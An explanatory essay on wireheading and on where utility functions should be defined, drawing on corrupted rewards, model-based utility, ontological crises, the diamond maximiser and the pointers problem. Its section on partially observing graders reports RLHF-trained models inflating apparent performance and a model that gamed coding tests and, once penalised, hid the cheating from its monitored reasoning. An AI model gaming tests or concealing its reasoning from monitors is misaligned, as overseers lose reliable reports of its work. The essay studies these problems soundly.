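Much less intelligent machines run into a similar problem. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) mention a system that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark had trained to play a boat-racing game. It learned to circle in a small lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which earned it a high score even though it lost every race. In a hypothetical example from the same paper, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward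 sensor and produces the maximum reading.

To describe such cases, Everitt and colleagues separate the true reward R(s), which measures how good a state s really is, from the reward that the agent observes:

observed reward in s = C_s(R(s)).

C is a corruption function, which can differ from state to state. In most of the house it leaves the true reward unchanged, and in the shower it turns every true reward into 1. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a similar set-up, with an unknown true utility function on states and a "self-delusion" function that alters what the agent sees.

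They measure failure by regret, the true reward an agent misses compared with an agent that knew the facts from the start. If the true rewards and the corruption can take any form, no policy does well in every case, and each policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. The proof pairs any environment with a second one, in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function undoes the change. The agent observes the same rewards in both environments, so it acts the same way in both, and whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. Mara would be in this position if she had to take seriously the possibility that her brother writes cheerfully only when he is ill, because she could not learn from his letters, however many he sent, whether that was true.

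Such total suspicion is unreasonable, so Everitt and colleagues made the problem easier. They assumed that the agent knows some states to be safe from corruption, that only a few of the other, risky states are corrupt, that it can reach any state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common among the risky states. They then compared an agent that maximises observed reward with one that maximises true reward and treats what it observes only as evidence. In some environments that meet these conditions, both agents lose an average of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of risky states. With ten risky states, that is 0.9 out of a possible 1.

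The second agent fails even though its utility function has the right domain. It would never stand in the shower just to see a high number, but it can't find out which states are corrupt. After exploring, it settles on the state whose reading looks like the best evidence of a high true reward, and that reading may be false. Defining utility on states instead of signals removes the motive to forge signals, but it doesn't give the agent the information it needs to pursue the right states.

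In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns the reward for standing in the shower only while it is standing there, so it never receives evidence against the false reading. Richer data can supply that evidence. Everitt and colleagues studied methods that let a machine learn about one state while it is in another, for example by watching a person who avoids the shower, reading stories, or asking someone for a careful evaluation. They call this decoupled feedback. If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from a safe state, or from more than 2q states, in which case a majority vote gives the right answer. The average regret of the agent that maximises true reward then falls to zero in the long run.

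If at most one of Mara's correspondents is lying and all of them have a clear view of her brother, three are always enough for her to learn the truth about him. Two are enough if they agree, since both would have to be lying for their shared report to be false. If she has only her brother's own letters, she can't check them against anyone else's.

The guarantee depends on most sources being accurate. Everitt and colleagues think this is plausible for faulty sensors, because a short circuit in the shower doesn't affect readings taken in the kitchen. They think the assumption is less suitable for a supervisor who makes systematic mistakes. For example, if everyone in the brother's town has agreed to spare Mara the truth, she will still be deceived if she goes with the majority.

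### Hibbard's repair

Hibbard proposed computing utility from the agent's model of its environment. He gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight. He believes they are in the kitchen and, since he can't hear them, that they are resting. He cares about their happiness and judges it from his mental picture of them, not from what he currently sees. He would therefore avoid a delusion that distorted this picture. He can also watch a film without being fooled, because what he sees updates his model of a make-believe world.

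An agent of Hibbard's kind first learns a model q from its history of actions and observations. It then finds the thing it is supposed to care about among the model's hidden variables. To score a possible history h, which may extend into the future, it works out how probable each sequence z of hidden states is given that history, and averages the utilities of those sequences:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z).

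Hibbard's utility function depends on the agent's actions as well as its observations, as Mara's two plans show. After she sends help, a cheerful letter means that her brother is certainly well, because honest letters are reliable. After she hires the forger, she learns nothing from the same letter, and the probability that he is well remains 0.5. A function of observations alone would have to give both cases the same utility. Hibbard's gives the first 1 and the second 0.5, because the history includes what Mara did.

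Her expected score for each plan is then:

- Sending help: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8
- Hiring the forger: 1 × 0.5 = 0.5

The same rule kept Mara's average confidence at 80 per cent whether or not she opened the sealed letter. For any plan a and any observations o that might follow it,

Σ_o P(o | a) · P(well | a, o) = P(well | a).

Mara can raise her expected score only by changing how healthy her brother is likely to be, not by changing what she will see. This holds because she evaluates the plan with the model she has now. Hiring the forger and then forgetting about it would make her more confident later, but her present model predicts that it wouldn't make her brother any healthier.

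Hibbard worked through two small artificial environments. In the first, a variable that the agent can observe directly keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent gets utility 1 whenever its previous action matches the variable and 0 otherwise, and it can overwrite its own observations. If it keeps watching, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the remaining one, for an average of 0.875. If it overwrites its observations, it can only guess, and its average is 0.5. In the second environment, the agent has to infer the relevant variable from two others, but it too does better by leaving its observations alone.

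Both agents need accurate observations because their success depends on acting on them. But if no news could affect anything Mara does, she might as well leave the letters sealed. Hibbard similarly notes that an agent that has learned a fully deterministic environment gains nothing from looking at it again. His repair removes the reward for self-deception, but the agent has a reason to keep looking only if information is useful to it. He acknowledges that two examples don't prove that agents of this kind never delude themselves.

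An agent might instead rewrite its utility function so that delusion has high utility. Hibbard proved that an agent won't do this if it discounts the future at a constant rate, nothing outside it can read or alter its program, and it changes itself only for a strict improvement. This is because the agent judges the change by its current utility function. Similarly, Mara, who now wants her brother to be well, has no reason to take a pill that would make her want cheerful letters instead.

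Someone else can still deceive her. If a neighbour forges the letters without her knowledge, her brother is well in her model, so she assigns the situation maximum utility. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives a starker example of a wrong model, in which a man mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair.

Hibbard's agent must also find the right variable in its learned model. In his example, the designer wants utility to be 1 when John Smith is healthy. The designer has to specify this before the agent has learned its model, so the agent is given a description of Smith, such as a name, an address and some photographs, and later searches the model for something that fits. Hibbard assumes that recognition software can do this, but admits that the search may fail. A researcher commenting on *We need a field of reward function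 design* on the Alignment Forum has the same doubt about machines that infer rewards from human behaviour, among others, because someone has to work out which variables in an unlabelled world-model correspond to a human, if any do.

### Other utility functions for AIXI

Rewards are still central to the theory of ideal agents. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents the standard definition of universal intelligence as the total reward an agent can expect across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. The definition rests on Richard Sutton's hypothesis that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a signal received from outside. Mara's goal fits this hypothesis only if someone gives her a signal that always tracks her brother's health.

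*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces the sum of rewards in AIXI with any continuous function of the agent's history. Continuity means roughly that a long enough initial part of a history determines its utility as precisely as one likes. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. For example, if an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t is worth 1 − 1/t, it should press the button eventually, but waiting one more step would always have been better.

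Their generalisation covers Hibbard's proposal. His agent adds up bounded utilities and discounts later ones, so the distant future makes little difference to the total, which is therefore continuous. But the utility function's domain is still the agent's own history of actions and observations, so facts about the world count only through what can be inferred about them from that history.

This makes it awkward to say what happens when the history ends. Some of the hypotheses that AIXI considers stop making predictions after a finite number of steps. Wyeth and Hutter describe two ways to interpret this, as a chance that the agent dies or as ignorance about what comes next, and the choice between them can reverse a decision. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at every step, while a risky action gives a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the history before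 the reward arrives. The first step has a weight of one half, and each later step has half the weight of the one before. On the death interpretation, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. On the ignorance interpretation, Wyeth and Hutter assume the worst continuation that the rewards allow, which here is a reward of 1 at every later step because no smaller reward exists. The risky policy is then worth 4/3, so the agent should take the risk.

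Neither convention describes what Mara wants for her brother after her death. He may live another thirty years, and she may care a great deal how he spends them, but none of those years will appear in her history. A designer who uses histories can give her final history a utility based on what she expected for him when she died, while a utility function over world states can count the years themselves.

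### Graders who see only part of what happened

So far, the utility function has belonged to the agent that was acting. In practice, developers often train a machine to produce work that people judge favourably. The usual method for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate outputs and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely.

Suppose Mara hires a machine to look after her brother and rates its work by the letters she receives. She wants him to be well, so her own utility function is correctly defined on the state of the world. If the machine looks after him honestly, it gets a good rating 80 per cent of the time. If it secretly replaces the letters, it gets a good rating every time. Training on Mara's ratings will therefore favour forgery, because the ratings depend on what she believes about her brother, whether or not it is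 true.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Leon Lang and colleagues (2024) mathematically defined two ways this situation can go wrong. In deceptive inflation, the machine makes its performance look better than it is, as in the forgery. In overjustification, it spends resources on making good work visible, to the detriment of the work. The machine might pay for reassuring photographs with money that would have bought medicine. Lang and colleagues proved that under certain conditions training on such feedback must produce at least one of these. They also found that if developers know exactly what the human evaluators could see and allow for it, the feedback in some cases determines what the evaluators want, but in others several different goals fit it equally well. This resembles the impossibility result for corrupted rewards, since the evaluators' ratings may not reveal whether they care about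 a difference they can't see.

Some trained models exploit the limits of their graders. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, published by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI in March 2025, describes a model that learned during training on programming tasks to make automatic tests pass without writing the program they were meant to test. It sometimes described the trick in its written reasoning first. When the researchers penalised such reasoning heavily, the model learned to keep cheating without mentioning it.

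Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training with rewards does not generally produce a system that values reward. In most training methods, the reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it, and what the system ends up pursuing depends on which computations those were. Turner and Quintin Pope apply the same idea to people in their "shard theory", which CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarizes. When someone sees a friend smile, the reward strengthens the thoughts that came before it, such as deciding to visit the friend. After many such events, she has a lasting disposition to seek the friend's company, but she doesn't thereby acquire a wish for the reward itself.

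If Turner is right, Ring and Orseau's conclusions apply to far fewer machines than they seem to. Their agent looks for the plan with the highest reward, so it uses the delusion box as soon as it believes the box exists. A trained system that has never used the box hasn't been reinforced for using it, and by the time it learns that the box exists, it may care about something other than reward.

Much therefore depends on what the system tries during training. Everitt and colleagues point out that tabular Q-learning, a simple method, converges in the limit on the policy that maximises observed reward, but only if the learner keeps trying every action in every state, including the shower. Large models explore far less thoroughly, which supports Turner's view. But the model that Baker and colleagues studied did find ways to cheat on tests during training, and training reinforced them. Their finding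 doesn't show whether the model valued high scores or had only acquired a habit of cheating, since either would produce the same behaviour on those tasks. To tell these apart, one would have to offer the model a high score by a route that training had never rewarded.

Turner's objection doesn't solve the problem with defining utility on reward. It implies that a designer's reward function doesn't specify the trained machine's goals. If a designer does build a machine to maximise the reward signal, that machine will still forge the signal.

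### Reward in the human brain

Human brains also seem to learn from something like reward, which suggests that we could define a person's utility by finding the reward function in her brain, without asking her anything. Butlin (2021), in *AI alignment and human reward*, considers this function as a target for AI systems meant to learn what people value. He points out that people value things in several ways, through various kinds of desires and preferences and, if they learn by reinforcement, through reward functions as well. The designer therefore has to choose among these.

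Taken literally, the proposal makes Mara's utility a function of events in her brain. A machine that served her by maximising it would have reason to forge letters, or to skip the letters and stimulate her brain directly with a wire. The proposal also misdescribes most of the people who refused the experience machine, since they presumably expected it to be rewarding.

A more careful version uses the brain's predictions of reward. *Human preferences as RL critic values* proposes to infer preferences from the critic, the part of a reinforcement learner that estimates future reward. A commenter on the proposal grants that the critic's estimate may be an estimate of how good things are according to the person at that moment, but doubts that this helps with alignment. The commenter argues that a critic can teach only if it works like a curriculum, giving reward for small improvements at first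 and more reward as it detects better things. Its estimates at any moment would therefore partly reflect how much the person has learned so far.

The most developed proposal of this kind comes from Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*. He thinks the economist's notion of preference is too crude, partly because it treats whatever goes on inside a person as a black box. A drug addict may want a drug and also want not to want it, but his purchases show only the first desire. Sotala suggests that human values are concepts covering the kinds of situation in which a person has received rewards. Through this association the concepts take on affect, meaning they feel good or bad to think about, and the person comes to value the situations for their own sake.

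On this account, Mara's values come from reward, but reward isn't what she values. She enjoyed her brother's company when they were children, so her concept of him acquired positive affect. Then he emigrated, and that reward stopped. Sotala calls values intrinsic if they survive the loss of the original reward and instrumental if they fade without it. If Mara still wants her brother to be well years later, her concern for him is intrinsic in this sense.

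There is some evidence that the brain recomputes the value of things as the body's needs change, rather than simply replaying past rewards. Sotala draws this conclusion from rats, which usually dislike intensely salty tastes but seek out salt when deprived of it, even before they have tasted it in that condition. The evidence for affect as the measure of value is weaker. Wanting and liking depend on different processes in the brain, and researchers can suppress one without the other. Sotala concentrates on liking because wanting without liking seems closer to compulsion, but he calls this a preliminary conjecture. He also admits that his account doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires.

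*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) similarly proposes that human values lie mainly in a web of concepts that people build through language and culture, while the reward system helps make some of those concepts attractive and others repellent.

Even Sotala's definition can allow forgery. He suggests that when a machine is unsure what someone would think of an unfamiliar situation, it could estimate how much reward she would receive from living in it, and so how she would come to value it. Mara might well come to value a life of cheerful letters, particularly if the machine first altered her brain so that she cared about nothing else. Sotala's safeguard is to evaluate the machine's own actions by the person's values too, and to rule out any change to her brain that those values reject. Mara would approve of the plan once it had been carried out, so the safeguard, like Hibbard's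 repair, works because it judges the plan by the standards she has beforehand.

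## Can utility be defined on states of the physical world?

A utility function over world states gives a machine no reason to forge letters, but "world state" can mean two things. A complete state is an entire way things could be, including everything that would then be true, in whatever vocabulary one describes it. Mara can therefore assign 1 to the complete states in which her brother is well and 0 to the rest. A fundamental state is a configuration of the basic entities of physics, such as particles or quantum fields, and a description of it in terms of field values has no entry for Mara's brother.

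Mara's definition on complete states is easy to write because it uses her word "brother", but it doesn't specify which states the word applies to. A definition on fundamental states wouldn't depend on her words. That would be useful to a designer, who could give it to a machine that has no concept of a brother.

### The argument from supervenience

The temperature of a gas supervenes on the motion of its molecules, which means that the temperature can't differ unless the motion does. Suppose that everything Mara values supervenes on the fundamental physical facts in the same way. Write π(w) for the fundamental state that belongs to the complete state w. Any two complete states with the same π(w) must then have the same utility. We can therefore define a function f that gives each fundamental state the utility of the complete states that share it, so that

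U(w) = f(π(w)).

So a utility function over fundamental states exists, and it represents Mara's preferences exactly.

A person's utility may depend on more than the world's current physical state. If Mara's brother had vanished this morning and an atom-for-atom copy had taken his place, the world could now be in exactly the physical state it would otherwise have been in, but the copy never shared a childhood with her. A utility function that distinguishes the two cases has to take whole physical histories as its input. Even physical histories would not be enough if a physical duplicate of our world could lack consciousness, as some philosophers think it could. Two worlds with the same physical history could then differ in utility for Mara if she cares whether her brother feels anything, and only a function of complete states, including any non-physical facts, could represent that difference.

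Even if we grant the premise, the argument shows only that f exists. The same reasoning proves that a function exists from physical histories to the number of good jokes told in Lisbon last year, which no physicist could write down. One way to specify a function is to list its values. For a toy universe of 300 cells, each on or off, the list would have 2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A short rule can replace the list for some functions, such as the number of cells that are on. For Mara's function, the rule would have to pick out the patterns that amount to her brother being well. The argument supplies no such rule, because it defines f by looking up the utilities of complete states, which assumes that someone has already sorted those states.

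### Translating a utility function into a new ontology

The argument also assumes that we know what the fundamental states are. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function depends on the movement of atoms. Then the agent adopts quantum theory, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined. The temperature may still supervene on the quantum facts, but the utility function takes atoms as its input and the new model may contain none. An agent's ontology is the set of things and properties that its model includes. In an ontological crisis, the agent replaces the ontology in which its utility function was stated, so the function is no longer well defined.

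De Blanc's method applies to finite models that resemble a POMDP without rewards. A matrix T for each action x holds the probabilities of moving between hidden states, and a matrix A holds the probability of each observation in each state.

Let U₀ be the utility function on the states of the old model, and suppose the agent now thinks that a new model is more accurate. De Blanc looks for a map φ from new states to old ones, so that the agent can score a new state by translating it and applying the old function. The map is stochastic, meaning that it sends each new state t to a probability distribution over old states s. The new utility is an average:

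U₁(t) = Σ_s φ(s | t) · U₀(s).

This φ serves the same purpose as the map from world states to Mara's variable that the concept function needed, except that an old model replaces her concepts.

Many maps are possible, and de Blanc wants the one that best preserves the structure of the two models, whatever names the states have. He adds a map in the opposite direction, φ⁻¹, which need not be an exact inverse. With both maps, each model can simulate the other. To predict what an action does in the new model, one translates the current state into the old model, applies the action there and translates the result back. He picks the pair of maps that minimises the total error of such predictions, including predictions of observations:

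Σ_x D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ_x D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities are exactly right and grows as they get worse. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra matrix in each observation term, and the dimensions don't fit. The version here follows his explanation in words.)

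In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them step by step. Different runs ended with different maps, and the table shows the best from ten runs. The last column applies that map to a goal de Blanc didn't consider, standing on the third of the four old squares.

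| New square | Old squares it maps to | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should still stand at the right end, as most people would expect. With the other goal, the new middle square is worth about half as much as the square to its right. That number comes, without a programmer choosing it, from how well the squares of one model predict those of the other.

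The translation is rougher than the result for the right end suggests. Suppose the agent is on the new middle square and steps right, which certainly takes it to square 4. The detour through the old model goes like this:

- Translated, the agent is on old square 2 with probability 0.503 and on old square 3 with probability 0.496.
- After the step, it is on old square 3 or old square 4, with the same probabilities.
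- De Blanc's φ⁻¹ sends old square 3 to new square 4 with probability 0.715, and old square 4 to new square 5 with certainty.

New square 4 therefore has a probability of 0.503 × 0.715 ≈ 0.36, and square 5 has a probability of about 0.50. The most likely predicted outcome is that the agent has reached the right end, when it is really one step short. De Blanc observes that translating a state and then translating it back nearly recovers it. This is true of most squares, but the new middle square has only a 0.276 probability of returning to itself, and is more likely to turn into either one of its neighbours. The agent's goal survives because the right end produces an observation that no other square does.

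Mara's goal has no such protection. Suppose her model has two hidden states, one in which her brother is well and one in which he is dead and a flawless forger writes his letters. Nothing she does changes either state, and both always produce cheerful letters. If she moves to a new model with the same structure, the map that matches each state to its correct counterpart has zero error, but so does the map that swaps them. If the program happened to find the swapped map, it would give the forgery state a utility of 1. A criterion based on prediction can't distinguish states that predict the same things, but a utility function over world states was supposed to improve on one over experiences by distinguishing those states.

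De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, defined only for a certain class of ontologies and intractable for large ones. He leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors or limbs change, when the models use time steps of different lengths, and when the models are continuous, as most physical theories are. He also thinks it would help to know how people reinterpret their own values after a change of ontology. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes de Blanc's paper as a preliminary examination of a problem that remains open. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a University of Tartu thesis, argues that this is a family of problems that differ in difficulty, and that a large group of them concern granularity. De Blanc's corridor example belongs in that group, since the agent only has to divide the same corridor more finely. Moving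 from atoms to quantum fields is a different kind of change, and the corridor example is no evidence that his method would work there.

### The diamond maximiser

The trouble remains even when the goal is more precise than a brother's health. *Diamond maximizer*, a page on Arbital, a website that explains problems in AI alignment, describes the task of writing a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond if it ran on an impossibly large computer. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bound to exactly four other carbon atoms, and the utility of a history is the total time that carbon atoms spend bound this way. Nobody knows how to write the program, even with unlimited computing power.

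Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* distinguishes two obstacles. First, the programmers may not know what carbon ultimately is. They can define it by its six protons, and protons by quarks, but there may be something more fundamental than quarks. Second, they may know exactly what diamond is but be unable to find it in the machine's model. For example, one of the programs that AIXI considers might predict the images from a webcam by simulating a civilisation whose members work out what the webcam will show next. If the number of diamonds is represented anywhere in that program, it may be in the simulated people's thoughts. According to the article, a machine is likely to run into the second obstacle long before it discovers new physics, because it will find more efficient ways to represent familiar things.

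A new ontology can also raise questions that nobody could have asked in the old one. Someone who knows about atoms but not nuclei has no opinion on whether carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, counts as carbon. It does if we define carbon as having six protons, but that definition is a choice, and a machine with a goal stated in older terms would have to make it for itself. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Once we describe people by their brain regions and mental abilities, we have to decide how much we care about animals that have only some of them.

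If such decisions depend on what we value, we can't rely on a map chosen for its predictive accuracy to get them right. *Implications of automated ontology identification*, on the Alignment Forum, raises a related puzzle about methods that would learn the translation from people's answers to factual questions. If finding the right translation requires understanding our values, it is unclear how a method trained only on those answers would gain that understanding.

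A sceptical commenter on Arbital's page thinks the example creates its own difficulty by tempting people to write the goal directly into a model of the world, which everyone agrees is a dead end. In the commenter's view, the machine could relearn what a programmer is under the new physics through the same process that taught it the first time. This is a good reason not to hard-code a list of atoms, but it gives up on defining utility on physical states, because the definition now depends on how the machine learns words from what it perceives. The commenter also grants that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a real problem.

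### Keeping the old ontology

De Blanc's agent has a problem because it changes models. An agent that defines both its probabilities and its utilities in one ontology, and considers no other, never has to change models. It fits every observation into that ontology, so its utility function always applies.

If the ontology is too poor, the agent cannot do this. Suppose the corridor agent's model has four squares, and the agent starts at the left end and steps right three times. According to the model, it must now see the right end. If it sees neither end, the model gives that observation probability zero, so the agent cannot use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs.

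With a richer ontology the agent can explain anything, but its goal may no longer apply to the things around it. Arbital describes an agent called AIXI-atomic, which considers only universes made of classical atoms, so a rule that identifies diamond by counting bonds between carbon atoms can run directly on every hypothesis it has. In our universe, its simplest explanation for the results of quantum experiments would be an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what its webcam shows. Its predictions could be excellent, but it would want diamonds in the universe that contains the computer, and it would regard any it could make here as patterns in a simulation. Arbital notes that it isn't obvious how such an agent would behave.

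AIXI-atomic assigns zero probability to every quantum universe, which has the same effect on its behaviour as not caring what happens in them. An agent that maximises expected utility chooses the action a with the highest Σ_w P(w) · U(w, a). For AIXI-atomic, quantum universes add nothing to this sum, because P(w) is zero for each of them. For an agent that takes quantum universes seriously but assigns them the same utility whatever it does, they add the same constant to the sum for every action. Neither changes which action has the highest sum, so both agents make the same choices.

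Mara could protect her ontology in the same way. If she considers only hypotheses in which the man who writes to her is her parents' son, she has to treat any DNA test that shows otherwise as a mistake or a fraud. Her utility function stays well defined, but she may spend money she would otherwise have sent him on exposing the laboratory. Designers who used today's physics would avoid AIXI-atomic's particular error, but physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century and may revise today's physics too.

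### From a physical structure to a utility function

Caspar Oesterheld works in the opposite direction in *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models* (2015), starting with a piece of the physical world and asking what preferences it has. He uses cellular automata, which are grids of cells whose values change by a fixed rule. In his general version, a world consists of a set of cells, a finite set of values that each cell can have, and a rule that determines the next state of all the cells from their current state. A structure is a finite group of cells with particular values. Mara and a stone would both be structures in such a world. Utility functions assign numbers to whole histories of the grid.

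To work out whether a structure str, existing at time i, has the utility function u, Oesterheld applies Bayes' theorem:

P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) · P(u) / P(str@i).

P(str@i | u) is the probability that a roughly rational agent who wanted to maximise u would have chosen this structure. Oesterheld takes the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that we can treat a thing as having goals if doing so explains its behaviour. A structure that is unusually good at increasing u is evidence for u. One that does no better than most other structures is weak evidence, which is why we don't say that a stone wants entropy to increase, although entropy increases in its presence. The prior, P(u), is how plausible u is before anyone looks at the structure. He suggests a simplicity prior, which makes a utility function less probable the longer its shortest description is in some programming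 language.

The goal attributed to Mara can depend on the prior. Suppose one candidate is a function of her letters and the other is a function of her brother's health, which takes ten more bits to describe. Each extra bit halves the prior probability, so the odds start at 1,024 to 1 in favour of the letters. Most of what Mara does serves both goals equally well and doesn't change the odds. But her brain is structured so that she would refuse a forger. If that structure is 50 times more likely when her goal is her brother's health, the odds are still about 20 to 1 for the letters. In a programming language that describes his health with ten fewer bits than the letters, the same evidence gives odds of 51,200 to 1 for his health. These numbers are invented, but physics doesn't determine which language to use.

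The likelihood P(str@i | u) is also harder to interpret when Mara is mistaken. If a forger has tricked her into sending him money, her structure is just what someone who wanted to make the forger rich would choose. It looks like a poor choice for someone who wants her brother to be well, unless the imagined chooser knows as little as Mara does or must choose a structure that will do well in many environments. Oesterheld leaves this distribution partly open and says that specifying it seems to require resolving disputes in decision theory about rational choice.

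Oesterheld doesn't claim that the calculation finds a true utility function. Only the structure exists, and its welfare in a history h is the average Σ_u P(u | str@i) · u(h). He then adds up the welfare of every structure at every time, so nobody has to decide in advance who counts. The result is a formal version of preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. A stone makes almost no difference to which action is best if nearly all its probability goes to constant utility functions, whose values no action can change. Oesterheld worries that trivial structures with trivial preferences might still dominate the total. He also sets aside the problem of comparing people's utilities, although doubling every number in one person's function would leave her preferences the same and double her weight in the sum.

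Unlike the supervenience argument, this formula specifies how to construct a utility function over physical histories. Once someone has fixed the two distributions, it determines the function without using any of Mara's concepts. But the formula is incomputable, and applying it to the real world would take complete information about every particle and a translation from cellular automata into actual physics. So we can't check whether it gives the right answer in the case of the forged letters.

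### Atoms in a simulation

AIXI-atomic disregards diamonds it believes are part of a simulation. Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, gives a reason to think this is a mistake. He argues that if we had always lived in a computer simulation, our world would still contain tables, electrons and protons. They would be made of bits, much as molecules are made of atoms. We would be wrong to think that electrons are fundamental, but most of our ordinary beliefs would be true.

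One of Chalmers's premises in *The Simulation Hypothesis* is that "Photons are whatever play the photon role". On this view, a physical theory describes a structure, and its terms refer to whatever has that structure in our world. Terence Horgan objects that we are directly acquainted with space through experience, and that nothing in a computer is arranged in that kind of space. Chalmers replies that experience presents space as Euclidean, absolute and fundamental, and that physics has already given us reason to doubt that any such space exists, though ordinary claims about size, such as that Michael Jordan is over six feet tall, are still true.

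If Chalmers is right, a utility function that counts carbon atoms can still work if we discover that we live in a simulation, provided that "carbon atom" means whatever plays the role of carbon. If it means a fundamental particle of a certain kind, the function already assigns zero to every diamond, because carbon atoms turned out to have parts. Arbital suggests something close to a role definition, in which a program searches its model of the world for things made of six each of three kinds of parts, with each thing bonded to four others like it in a tetrahedron. This would find ordinary carbon without mentioning protons, but it would miss carbon-14, which has eight neutrons. Defining things by their role would not help with ghosts, since nothing plays their role.

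A role definition also has to say where to look. If anything that plays the carbon role in any simulation counted as carbon, a diamond maximiser might find it cheaper to simulate diamonds than to make them. Chalmers's own version is narrower, because the role only serves to identify what carbon is in our world, and something else could play the same role elsewhere without being carbon. In passages that Gaultier (2023) quotes, Chalmers says that quantum processes constitute tables, while computational processes constitute simulated ones. (Infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which an agent's losses depend on which computations the universe runs, drops atoms from the definition altogether.)

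If Mara and her brother had always lived in a simulation, he would be as real as she is, so she would have no reason to care about him less. But in the scenario Chalmers describes, people's minds are outside the simulated physics and send signals to their simulated bodies. If a program replaced her brother's mind and sent the same signals, every simulated atom would move as before. Any utility function over those atoms would therefore give both cases the same value, even though Mara would want her brother to be there.

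## Are a person's values functions of their own concepts?

Mara's own variable, "my brother is well", distinguishes her brother both from a program that moves his simulated body and from a skilled forger. No function of atoms or letters does both. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth (2020) argues that human values in general take variables of this kind as inputs. He thinks the main conceptual obstacle to AI alignment is saying what such variables correspond to outside a person's head.

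### From unseen strangers to latent variables

Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gets there by ruling out the alternatives:

- People care about things they will never observe. Someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and never find out. More observations may not help, because a real smile and a forced one can look alike. So values aren't functions of sensory data.
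- People care about high-level things such as trees, cars and other people. They did so long before anyone had heard of quantum fields, and nobody knows the full state of the world even now. So the inputs aren't complete low-level states.
- People care how these things are, not how they seem. A machine that tricks someone into thinking all is well has not made it so. So the inputs aren't the person's own estimates.

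The remaining candidate inputs are the true values of latent variables in the person's world-model, as in the concept function from the start of this report. The first and third premises are generalisations about people, and the experience machine surveys suggest that they hold for most people but not everyone. The second premise is harder to deny, but it doesn't by itself show that the inputs are variables in a model. One could say that Mara's utility depends on her brother himself, and that her concept is only her means of thinking about him. Wentworth brings in the model because people can be wrong about which high-level things exist. Someone can want ghosts to be happy, and if there are no ghosts, nothing in the world can be the input.

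He concludes that talk of someone's values "actually being satisfied" is a type error, the programmer's term for giving a function the wrong kind of input, such as asking for the square root of a word. Mara's utility function takes the value of a variable in her model as input, but the physical world contains particles and fields. It makes no sense to apply her function to the world until someone says which arrangements of particles count as "yes".

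This is too strong as a general claim. In probability theory, a latent variable X is a function that assigns a value to each world in Ω, the set of possible worlds the model allows for. If the actual world w is in Ω, then X(w) is the variable's true value, whether or not anyone knows it. Merging states is harmless here, as it is with Savage's eggs. The problem arises when the model leaves out the actual world, as Mara's does if a hospital swapped two infants. Even with a good model, a machine that doesn't share Mara's concepts still has to work out which physical states fall under which concept.

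To Mara, "my brother" feels like a man who lives abroad, not a variable in a model. Wentworth's pointers problem is to say which functions of which variables in the environment, or in some other world-model, correspond to the latent variables in her model, and what "correspond" means here. He took the name from posts by Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. In programming, a pointer is a value that gives the location of something else.

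Wentworth thinks there is some hope of finding what a person's concepts refer to in the world. The concept of a tree, for example, refers to a pattern that occurs in many places, and we can learn something about other trees by examining one. An alien with a very different world-model could discover the same pattern because it helps with prediction. But some concepts, such as that of a perpetual motion machine, probably refer to nothing.

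### Lazy evaluation and the stranger in Mumbai

To show that the problem doesn't depend on human irrationality, Wentworth models the person as an ideal reasoner. Her world-model is a causal network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Part of Mara's network would be

help sent → brother's health → letter.

She chooses the action a that maximises

E[u(X) | do(a)],

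where X stands for all the variables in her network, and do(a) means that she uses the probabilities that would hold if she brought a about. Most of these variables are latent. Even a perfect reasoner couldn't work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

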